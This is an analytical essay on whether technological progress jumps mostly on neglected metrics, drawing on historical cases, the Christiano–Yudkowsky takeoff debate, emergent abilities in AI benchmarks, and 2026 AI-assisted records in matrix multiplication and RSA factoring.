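An early course of penicillin cured 80 to 85 percent of the syphilis patients who completed it, while the previous treatment, arsenic and bismuth, cured over 90 percent. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects. Perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured, so it cured about 23 percent of those who started. Nearly everyone could finish a course of penicillin, so its success rate among patients who started was about three and a half times as high.

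AI Impacts tentatively guesses that penicillin was not a large discontinuity in the overall cost of syphilis treatment, including its unpleasantness, because arsenic drugs had already been a huge advance over mercury in 1910. No data series exists to check this. The length of treatment alone suggests a large discontinuity, since it fell from about a year to eight days, a factor of 46. For a step that large in 1943 to be less than 100 years ahead of an exponential trend, treatment length would have had to halve at least every 24 years up to 1910, which would mean that a course of mercury in 1810 lasted about 18 years.

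Mercury treatment typically lasted years, but probably not that long, so penicillin may well have been a large discontinuity in treatment time. The change in side effects may have mattered as much to patients. Mercury had killed many of them, and arsenic could still cause serious poisoning, while penicillin's side effects were apparently bearable.

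## Do jumps fall mainly on metrics nobody was optimizing?

Doctors had worked for decades to improve the cure rate among patients who finished treatment. Penicillin hardly changed that rate, but it cut the length of treatment by a factor of 46. The Paris Gun set a height record while Krupp was trying to increase range. Cases like these suggest that progress is gradual on the metrics people are trying hard to improve, and that jumps happen on other metrics.

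Jumps should be rarer on metrics that are profitable to improve, because many people work on them and find the easy gains early. Each person builds on the best existing version, so the next one is usually only a little better. A neglected metric still has easy gains left, so it can jump the first time someone seriously tries to improve it, or when someone pursuing a different goal improves it by accident.

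In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) used this argument to answer a comparison with evolution. Some people reason that humans can build spacecraft and chimpanzees can't, although their brains are similar, so perhaps a small improvement to an AI system could also have enormous effects. Christiano replied that evolution never selected apes for being useful. A species can change gradually on the measure evolution selects for and very quickly on others, much as features of technology that nobody is optimizing change quickly all the time. People who build AI will be trying to make it useful, so he expected its usefulness to grow more steadily. He also argued that a slightly worse version of any invention is easier to build, so someone will usually build it first.

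In 2021 Christiano defended this view in written conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By then he framed it as a claim about odds. Where many people are working on a problem and progress has been slow and steady, he expected giant jumps to be rare and to make up a minority of total progress. He argued that new technologies mostly start out worse than the ones they replace, and that investors in big fields notice them before they pull ahead. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, applied this to the Wright brothers. Many people try to lower the cost of travelling a mile, and the first aeroplane did not lower it. Almost nobody was competing on height flown, so a jump in height would not be surprising.

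### What extra effort does to a lead in years

A small model makes part of the argument exact. Suppose people set λ records a year on average, and the average record raises the metric by an amount *s*. Progress then runs at λ*s* a year. A record that raises the metric by *x*, after the usual wait of 1/λ years, is ahead of the trend by

$$D = \frac{x}{\lambda s} - \frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{x}{s} - 1\right).$$

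If a field sets one record every five years, a step only three times the average size puts it ten years ahead of trend. If it sets five records a year, the step has to be 51 times the average. Suppose large steps are fairly common, with a 1/(4*k*²) chance that a step is more than *k* times the average. Then a ten-year discontinuity happens about once every 180 years in the field with fewer records, and about once every 2,000 years in the other.

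In this model, effort makes steps more frequent but doesn't change their size. That is enough to produce the predicted pattern, so the pattern comes partly from measuring jumps in years of progress. Ten years of progress is a 22 percent gain for a metric that grows 2 percent a year, and a 29-fold gain for one that grows 40 percent a year. Effort that speeds up a field automatically makes the ten-year threshold harder to reach. A fair test of the argument would therefore also compare the jumps as ratios.

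The model assumes that more people produce more records, which may be false. If a field's progress depends on two or three big ideas, a thousand extra researchers may find them sooner without adding any small steps in between.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky thought that money often goes to the wrong projects. The Wright Flyer was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor was a tiny part of military research. In his view, important advances very often come from corners of a big field where so few people work that their efforts don't overlap. He thought progress would be smooth only if investors knew in advance which path would pay off and acted on it. He did not think the world works like that. Before Covid-19, for example, nobody had vaccine factories built and waiting, even though they would have been enormously valuable.

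Yudkowsky also denied that a nearly finished invention has nearly the same effect as the finished one. A nuclear reaction depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. Over 10,000 rounds of fission, a reaction with an average of 0.999 shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, while one with an average of 1.001 grows by about as much, though the two reactor designs are almost identical. The worse version did exist first, as Christiano's argument requires, but perhaps only an hour earlier. Yudkowsky made the same objection about Bitcoin. He knew of no earlier cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

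He thought Christiano had explained away the example of evolution too quickly. A fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans abilities in a huge range of fields that their ancestors had never encountered. So there are designs in which a small change has very wide effects, whatever evolution was selecting for, and engineers might find one too. He did not think usefulness would necessarily rise smoothly just because people would be aiming for it this time.

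Yudkowsky was suspicious of the smooth graphs as well, since people who like them can always find some industries that have them. He suggested that even the atomic bomb could look like business as usual if someone measured destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry. Christiano conceded that the bomb was closer to a real jump than almost anything else. But he pointed out that it took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. He asked for other examples with a comparable impact.

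Judging by the cost figures, the first bombs were no clear improvement in energy per dollar, which fits Yudkowsky's joke. This supports Christiano's view only if governments were mainly trying to destroy things cheaply. The MAUD Committee cared more about concentrated destruction and saving aircraft than about price. The bomb did some 200 times as much damage per aircraft, so it jumped on a measure that its buyers badly wanted to improve.

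### Counting jumps by class of metric

AI Impacts sorted its trends by how close each one comes to the purpose of the technology, and the counts at first look like strong support for Christiano:

| Class of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Per trend | Trends with at least one | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |
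| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |

Five subjects account for nearly all of these. In the published results for each case, structure heights have 25 discontinuities and ship size has 19 (17 for warships and two for the *Great Eastern*). Together that is 44 of the 73 in the top row, or 60 percent. Atlantic crossings have 16, bridge spans eight, and altitude records six. These counts add up to 74, one more than the project's own total, so the attribution must be nearly right.

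Many of the 73 discontinuities also repeat an event already counted. The Empire State Building appears four times, once for each definition of the height record, and Columbus's second voyage appears three times. The full set of 88 discontinuities comes from 63 events, and the 73 come from 48 events if no event falls into two classes.

Without ships and structures, the remaining product-feature trends still average 3.6 discontinuities each, assuming those two subjects make up eight of the 16 trends, the split that best fits the totals. Counting by subject instead of by trend changes the comparison more, because the two kinds of feature then jump about equally often. Product features jumped in five subjects out of seven or eight, with the exceptions including land speed and the firing rate of guns. Technical features jumped in four out of five: superconductors, light intensity, explosives and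 slow light (experiments that slow light down inside a material). Only half of the technical trends have a jump because the fifth subject, particle accelerators, contributes three smooth trends.

The performance proxies do look smoother, but there are only six of them. The length of the records may also explain some of the difference, since the series for structure heights covers about 12,000 years and the one for chess programs covers 34 years of very fast progress. Grace adds that people may be better at spotting jumps in product features, which are easy to measure, and so may have suggested features that had jumped. The three value proxies had no jumps, but she thinks the project was more likely to miss jumps there.

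A bigger problem is that a measure classed as a "feature" was not necessarily neglected. Physicists build accelerators to reach higher energies and had spent decades looking for higher critical temperatures, and shipping lines competed openly on the speed of Atlantic crossings, yet all three measures are classed as features. The table compares measures by how close they are to a technology's purpose, which doesn't show how much effort went into improving them. Grace's 2020 list of unanswered questions included whether trends jump less when more effort goes into maximizing them.

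### The same ocean with and without a contest

Atlantic crossings offer a more direct test, because the amount of competition changed over time. Between 1841 and 1909, when liners were competing for the Blue Riband, only one of more than fifty records was a discontinuity. The *Oregon* set it, and it represented barely ten years of progress at the previous rate. There were five discontinuities between 1919 and 1974, when the record seems to have mattered less. The captain of the airliner that set the subsonic record in 1979 gave the impression that the attempt was a late idea rather than a major effort. AI Impacts takes the contrast between the two periods as weak support for the idea that jumps are more common on metrics that get little attention.

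"Weak" seems right, because the liners were all steamships, while the largest later jump came with a new kind of vehicle. A famous title also encourages people to record every small gain. For the centuries between Columbus and 1841, AI Impacts had to rely on a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages, which yielded only three record crossings. It did not try to measure discontinuities in that period. Neglected metrics tend to have sparse records, which can make an ordinary acceleration look like a jump.

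Comparing the Atlantic record with the official airspeed record avoids some of these problems, since both depended on the same generations of aircraft. Pilots, manufacturers and air forces tried directly to break the airspeed record, and it had one discontinuity between 1903 and 1976, of 19 years. The Atlantic record had four between 1938 and 1974, of 19 to 25 years. This is probably the best evidence for the argument in the collection, but an aircraft also needed enough range to cross the ocean, and a requirement like that can produce jumps however hard people are trying to improve the metric.

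Bridges fit the idea that records can be by-products. Grace judged that only one span, the George Washington Bridge's in New York, was clearly far out of line with earlier ones. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a then-unconfirmed theory that the weight of a very long deck would help steady it. His span was about 350 times as long as its deck was thick, compared with about 60 times for a typical long suspension span. The width of the Hudson determined the bridge's length, and the traffic waiting to cross justified building it, so nobody needed to care about the span record.

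### Jumps under heavy competition

Superconductors are the hardest case for the argument. Physicists had been trying to raise the critical temperature since 1911, and in 1987 it jumped by 140 years' worth of progress. A defender can say that physicists had neglected the approach rather than the metric. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who discovered the first cuprate superconductor in 1986, had given up on the usual alloys in 1983 and turned to oxides, which few others were studying for this purpose. But this is almost exactly Yudkowsky's point that a field can be crowded while very few people work on the approach that matters.

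Even that defence applies only to the 1986 discovery, which was 26 years ahead of the trend. The much larger jump came a year later, after the discovery had prompted a rush to study similar materials. More people were probably trying to raise the critical temperature in early 1987 than ever before.

Before the atomic bomb, armies had long wanted stronger explosives and had paid heavily for them. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project then presumably spent far more on explosives research than anyone had before. The sudden rise in effort stands out. Any rule about neglect therefore needs to be clear about whether neglect is judged by effort over the previous decades or in the year of the jump, because the two give opposite answers for the bomb.

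Land speed is a difficult case for similar reasons. In 1964 and 1965, jet-car drivers trying to beat one another's records raised the speed in many steps, as the model predicts, but the steps came so close together that the year-end figures show a leap.

### Is any metric that jumped neglected in hindsight?

After a metric has jumped, it is usually possible to define its field so narrowly that almost nobody was working in it. One reader of the 2021 conversations raised this objection using the example of aeroplanes. Few people were working on heavier-than-air machines in 1903, but a fair number were working on flight as a whole, which included balloons and airships. Similarly, a small software company that beats a giant can be counted as the only firm working on its particular problem, or as one of thousands writing software.

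Another reader replied that narrow fields should be jumpier than broad ones, since the jumps in a broad field average out. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who has to choose the field's boundary before knowing where the next advance will come from.

The same difficulty came up when Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating system for players. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in roughly five, or a lead of 11 years. Christiano had first put the lead at about six years and settled on ten. He thought the jump was unsurprising because very few people had worked on Go before a large laboratory took it up. Yudkowsky worried that someone might have gone looking afterwards for a unit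 that made the progress seem predictable, but Christiano pointed out that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed again over EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games from far less play than its predecessors. Yudkowsky presented it as evidence against steady progress. Christiano answered that few people had been working on that test and that gains of two to four times a year were normal there. He thought jumps like this probably made up more than ten percent of progress in the field, unless DeepMind had already made a serious attempt. Each of these answers may be correct, but almost any jump can be explained away like this if nobody records such estimates beforehand.

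Christiano named three things that should make a jump less likely: how many people worked on earlier projects, how directly they aimed at this metric, and how large the new project is by comparison. All three can be measured in advance. For each metric and decade, a researcher could record the money spent on improving the metric, the prizes on offer, the number of independent groups competing, and how much each had changed since the decade before. Anyone trying to raise the metric, by any method, would count as working on it. Someone who doesn't know the results should do the rating before anyone calculates the discontinuities.

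Even a strong correlation between effort and smooth progress would not show which causes the other. Smooth progress may also attract effort, since a field with many small improvements to make can employ many people to make them, while a field that depends on rare large ideas supports only a few. Cases where effort changed for outside reasons, such as a new prize, would help separate the two effects.

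The table below applies a crude version of the rule to twenty cases. A metric counts as contested if at least two independent groups had spent ten years or more trying to improve that specific metric. The ratings were made with the outcomes already known, so they illustrate the method but can't replace a blind test.

Large jumps occurred in three of the 12 contested cases, two of the four uncontested ones and all four unclear ones. If the unclear cases count as uncontested, the argument looks strong, with large jumps in six of eight uncontested cases and three of 12 contested ones. If they count as contested, the difference nearly disappears, with large jumps in two of four uncontested cases and seven of 16 contested ones. Every uncontested case had a jump of at least ten years, but most cases are in the collection because someone thought they looked sudden.

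| Metric | Who was pursuing it | Contested? | Largest jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic speed, liners to 1909 | Rival shipping lines | Yes | 10 |
| Official airspeed | Pilots, manufacturers, air forces | Yes | 19 |
| Land speed | Drivers and their teams | Yes | None on the long trend |
| Human altitude, 1961 | American and Soviet programmes | Yes | 23 |
| Height of buildings, 1908 | Companies and cities wanting a landmark | Yes | 383 |
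| Critical temperature, 1987 | Physicists | Yes | 140 |
| Particle energy | Physicists | Yes | None |
| Explosive energy per kilogram, 1945 | Armies, then the Manhattan Project | Yes | About 7,000 |
| Chess program ratings | Programmers | Yes | None |
| Telecommunications capacity | Telephone and cable companies | Yes | None clear |
| Cotton ginned per person, 1793 | Gin makers | Yes | 10 to 25 |
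| Syphilis deaths | Doctors and health campaigns | Yes | None |
| Atlantic speed, 1919 | Liners until 1909, then fliers seeking a prize for crossing at all | Unclear | 351 |
| Atlantic message speed, 1858 | Shipping lines and one cable company | Unclear | 2,085 |
| Altitude of objects, 1918 | Weather scientists; Krupp wanted range | Unclear | 227, or about 16 |
| Light intensity, 1943 | Lamp makers, who also wanted cheap light | Unclear | About 1,000 |
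| Atlantic speed, 1938 to 1974 | Few people; most wanted fast aircraft generally | No | 25 |
| Ship size, 1858 | Brunel, who wanted range and capacity | No | 416 |
| Warship size | Navies, which wanted guns and armour | No | 77 |
| Bridge span | Engineers with a particular river to cross | No | Over 100 |

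## AI test scores: how a scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden

Chess programmers competed for decades without producing a jump in ratings equal to ten years of progress. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the top rating rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. Its largest departure from the trend was about four years of progress in 2008 (or a bit over five years in 2007, according to the project's methodology page). Part of that jump came from faster computers, which the association introduced at the same time as a much stronger program.

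The most famous event in computer chess looked far more abrupt. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The score was level before the last game, so that game decided whether a machine had beaten the best human. Unlike a rating, which takes account of every game, a match result records only who won.

AI Impacts' other AI case is AlexNet, a neural network that mislabelled only 16.4 percent of images in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25 percent. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend when progress is measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its inverse. The results differ because AI Impacts assumed a straight-line trend for each measure.

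The trend before AlexNet consists of only two points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate of 2010 as 28.2 percent, and combining that with a best rate of 25.8 percent for 2011 reproduces all three results. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet's lead would have been about six, nine or twelve years, and a twelve-year lead counts as a substantial discontinuity.

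### Fifty steps in a row

Many AI tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a completely correct answer is

$$A = p^n.$$

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance that all 50 are right | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
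| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.901 adds about 0.03 points to the score on the 50-step task, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.991 adds about three points, a hundred times as much.

Suppose the error rate per step halves every year, from 20 percent to 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The score then rises from 0.001 percent to 0.5, 8, 28 and 53. A straight line through the first two scores reaches the third 13 years too late. An exponential curve through the same two gives an impossible third score of 186 percent. A forecaster who extrapolated the error rate per step and then converted it to a score would have been right every year.

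A small test also hides early progress. A model with a true score of 0.5 percent has about a 60 percent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions.

Real mistakes are not independent. For a given average accuracy, the chance of a completely correct answer can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; 1 - n(1-p)) \;\le\; A \;\le\; p.$$

If a 50-step answer counts only when every step is right, a model that averages 95 percent accuracy per step can score anywhere from 0 to 95 percent, depending on how its errors are spread across questions. For example, a model might get every step right on nine questions in ten and half the steps right on the tenth. It would average 95 percent per step and score 90 percent, compared with about 8 percent if errors were equally likely at every step and independent of each other. If the model improves by mastering more questions, its score rises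 about as smoothly as its accuracy per step.

Accuracy can also change during a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its attempts.

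Accuracy fell partly because the text grew longer and partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Only the first effect lowers the chance of a perfect run, because the second begins after the run has already failed. If accuracy falls steadily from 0.99 on the first step to 0.90 on the fiftieth, the chance of a perfect run is 6 percent, compared with 61 percent if accuracy stays at 0.99.

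Correcting mistakes has the opposite effect. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right but corrects nine-tenths of its mistakes is effectively 99 percent accurate, which raises its chance of completing a 50-step task from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering did not become more error-prone after making mistakes. The best of these in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

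### Abilities that appeared with scale

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots published test scores for five families of models against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 10²³ operations.

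On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without a major change of design, using about eight times as much computation.

Wei and colleagues also hand-sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They listed 58 as improving smoothly and 25 as emerging with GPT-3 or LaMDA, while others emerged only with PaLM.

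Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules contributed to the apparent jumps. On six of the emergent tasks, smaller models improved in cross-entropy loss even while their scores stayed near chance. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct text, so it can improve while the model's answers are still wrong. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks and under scores that give partial credit.

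In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules had produced many of the jumps. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is ℓ, the probability of one correct token is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting *L* tokens right is roughly

$$A \approx e^{-L\ell}.$$

They acknowledged that this wrongly assumes independent mistakes, but the resulting curves looked much like the published jumps.

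Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on multiplication and addition. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

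Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as putting a threshold on a continuous score. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 49 to 51 percent goes from no credit to full credit. If the questions are about equally hard, the model starts getting most of them right at about the same time. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

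They also found that two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all results used those two metrics, since popular metrics will account for most findings of any kind. Their answer on partial credit is stronger, because in simulations BLEU and ROUGE, two of the partial-credit scores that Wei and colleagues had relied on, also fell sharply when the error rate rose slightly.

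Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately. A network that read handwritten digits improved smoothly, but its ability seemed to appear suddenly when they gave it credit only for reading several digits in a row correctly. They did not claim that every jump is an illusion.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a case where changing the metric didn't make improvement look steady. On MMLU and C-Eval, both multiple-choice exams, models began to improve only once their training loss fell below a certain level, whether they were measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct choice. Scores started rising at that level rather than jumping all at once, but someone extrapolating from the weaker models would still have failed to predict the improvement.

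Chance also affects scores, because each training run starts from random parameters, but researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. As models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, apart from an abrupt change between two and three layers.

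A gradual change in the odds can therefore look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success is 10 percent for a small model, 50 percent for a medium one and 90 percent for a large one. Someone who trains one of each has an 81 percent chance of seeing the small model fail and the large one succeed. The medium model is equally likely to fail or succeed, so the apparent jump is equally likely to come at either step.

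Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a real language model. They randomly reset its last layer 80 times and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When a tenth of the data was MMLU, some runs scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The runs near zero had not learned to answer in the required format, so much of this jump reflected format rather than knowledge.

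In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten individual training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. They compared copies of each model saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000 steps of training. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one copy and the next. The timing varied at random, but larger models learned the task earlier on average.

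The rise coincided with a change in attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues put the later attention patterns into the copy of the model saved just before the jump, that copy recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the model itself had changed. But each test was a single question, and an average over many questions would rise more gradually if a model learned them at different times.

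*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still can't reliably tell which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Predicting scores from training loss

A forecaster could predict the training loss first and then convert it into a test score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and score in only 18, or 39 percent. Only some of the other 28 showed sudden jumps. On others, models got worse as their loss improved, or the results were noisy or showed no trend. Scores on one test of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in another, which used fewer answer options.

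Predicting the loss itself is easier, even from very small models, if researchers tune them thoroughly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. Testing four combinations of training settings at each size showed no trend, but testing 256 gave an accurate one. The paper also relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities.

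The Qwen2.5 runs cast doubt on that assumption, because their training losses formed a single smooth cluster while their MMLU results split into separate groups. Average loss may therefore be a poor guide to scores near the point where a model first becomes able to learn a task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes training a neural network to predict future scores from past scores and the loss on each token, rather than from average loss alone.

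### What a nearly correct answer is worth

If a smooth measure tracks the score, a forecaster can use it to predict a jump. But a small error in the smooth measure can produce a large error in the predicted score. On the 50-step task, an accuracy of 0.97 per step gives a score of 22 percent, while 0.98 gives 36 percent.

The all-or-nothing score may still be what matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, just as an aeroplane that could fly nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic could not set a crossing record. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model's economic value may depend on how long a task it can finish. Raising accuracy on each step from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the single-step score, but it lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no studies on whether human judgments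 have such thresholds.

How sudden the improvement looks to a user depends largely on how hard mistakes are to fix. Suppose finding and fixing each wrong step takes a programmer as much effort as writing three steps from scratch. Using the model for a 50-step program then saves 70 percent of the work at a per-step accuracy of 0.90, 85 percent at 0.95 and 97 percent at 0.99. Someone who can't find the mistakes needs a program that works the first time, and the chance of getting one at those accuracies is 0.5 percent, 8 percent and 61 percent.

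## AI progress in 2025 and 2026 on several measures

Some recent AI results don't depend on test scores. In 2026 AI systems set records on two problems people had worked on for decades, matrix multiplication and the factoring of large numbers. The matrix multiplication record may be a thousand years ahead of its trend, while the two factoring records were each less than ten years ahead.

### A thousand years or thirteen

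A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the obvious way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81 operations, and mathematicians have been trying to lower that power ever since. They call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication.

By 2024 the record for the matrix multiplication exponent was about 2.371, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). OpenAI reported a machine-generated result below 2.258 in late September 2026 and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Several mathematicians have since proved the same bound in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit method. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof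 that no method can do better than 9/4.

How early this was depends almost entirely on where the trend starts. The record was already 2.3755 in 1990, so it had barely moved for 34 years. Measured from 1990 and from 1969, the lead is

$$D_{1990} = \frac{2.37134 - 2.25}{(2.37548 - 2.37134)/34} - 2 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ years,}$$

$$D_{1969} = \frac{2.37134 - 2.25}{(2.80735 - 2.37134)/55} - 2 \approx 13 \text{ years.}$$

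The shape of the trend matters much less. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries to write down, so a forecaster might have expected the gap between the exponent and 2 to shrink by a constant percentage each year. That trend gives about 1,200 years if it starts from 1990 and 26 years if it starts from 1969.

About 99 percent of the fall between 1969 and 2024 came before 1990. The 13-year figure averages a fast period with a stalled one, and nobody following the field in 2024 would have expected the fast period to resume. AI Impacts usually starts a new trend where the slope clearly changes, which also favours starting the trend in 1990. But the stall makes the threshold very easy to pass. On the trend from 1990, an improvement from 2.3713 to 2.3699 in 2026 would have counted as a substantial discontinuity. The actual gain of 0.12 equals about six years of progress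 at the pace of 1969 to 1990.

Maier expects no change in practical computing, because the exponent only describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. It leaves out constant factors. If a method takes *K* × *n*^(9/4) operations, it beats the obvious one only when

$$n > K^{4/3}.$$

If *K* were a thousand, the new method would be faster for matrices with more than 10,000 rows. If *K* were a million, the threshold would be 100 million rows, and storing one such matrix at four bytes per entry would take 40 petabytes. The new method has therefore produced no jump so far in the speed of real programs.

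### Two factoring records in sixteen days

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers whose product forms part of a key. Researchers test its strength on a published list of challenge numbers. (Some of their names count decimal digits and others count bits, or binary digits.)

| Number | Bits | Date of factoring | Years ahead of the trend since 2009 |
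|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | Start of trend |
| RSA-240 | 795 | November 2019 | Too few earlier points |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 12 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 1 year late |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | 6 |

Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, as Cook (2026) reported the same day in *New RSA number factored*. RSA-896 followed sixteen days later, and Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, says he factored it with Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic. From 2009 to 2020, the record for the largest RSA number factored had grown by about six bits a year. At that rate, the 33 bits that RSA-260 added would have taken five and a half years, but they took six and a half. RSA-896 added another 34 bits, which put it about six years ahead of the trend measured from RSA-260, but less than five years ahead measured from the 2020 record.

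The only ten-year jump in the table came in 2020, when a research group beat its own three-month-old record without help from AI. That jump disappears if the trend starts in 2005, when the record was 663 bits. Few groups attempt these numbers, so the dates of the records depend partly on when someone decided to try.

AI agents helped set both of the 2026 records by adapting existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), not by finding a better factoring method. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's results as faster engineering rather than a mathematical break. It also lists the 895-bit RSA-270 as factored in 2026, but that result doesn't change the record.

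The trend in cost is similar, though the figures are rough. Factoring RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years of processor time across tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). By the standard estimate for the method used, RSA-896 needed almost seven times as much computation. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the RSA-896 work at about 30 GPU-years over ten days. If a core costs 2 cents an hour and a GPU $2, the two computations cost about $470,000 and $530,000. The price of a given amount of factoring would then have fallen about sixfold in six and a half years, close to the usual pace for computer hardware. Other hourly prices would change that result considerably. The saving in programmers' time may have been much larger, but nobody has data on it over time.

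RSA keys are now supposed to have at least 2,048 bits, and Cook estimates that breaking one would take roughly 10 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Older 1,024-bit keys are much closer to the limit of what can be broken. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind found two ways to reduce the work needed to attack them.

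The proved limits on factoring jumped much further than the records did. For methods that make no random choices, the best proved running time for factoring a number *N* had been about *N*^(1/5). *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proved that the power can shrink towards zero as *N* grows. Lowering the power from 1/4 to 1/5 had taken from the mid-1970s until about 2020. The fall from 1/5 to zero is four times as large, which puts the result about 175 years ahead of a straight-line trend.

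It made no key easier to break. The number field sieve, the method used for all the records in the table, already seemed to run that fast, though nobody had proved it. A similar confusion probably contributed to a rumour in November that an AI company had found a fast way to break RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names six AI-generated papers from Google as a likely source. A security executive it cites says these papers only proved how fast the existing sieve is.

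### Why a count of famous theorems jumps

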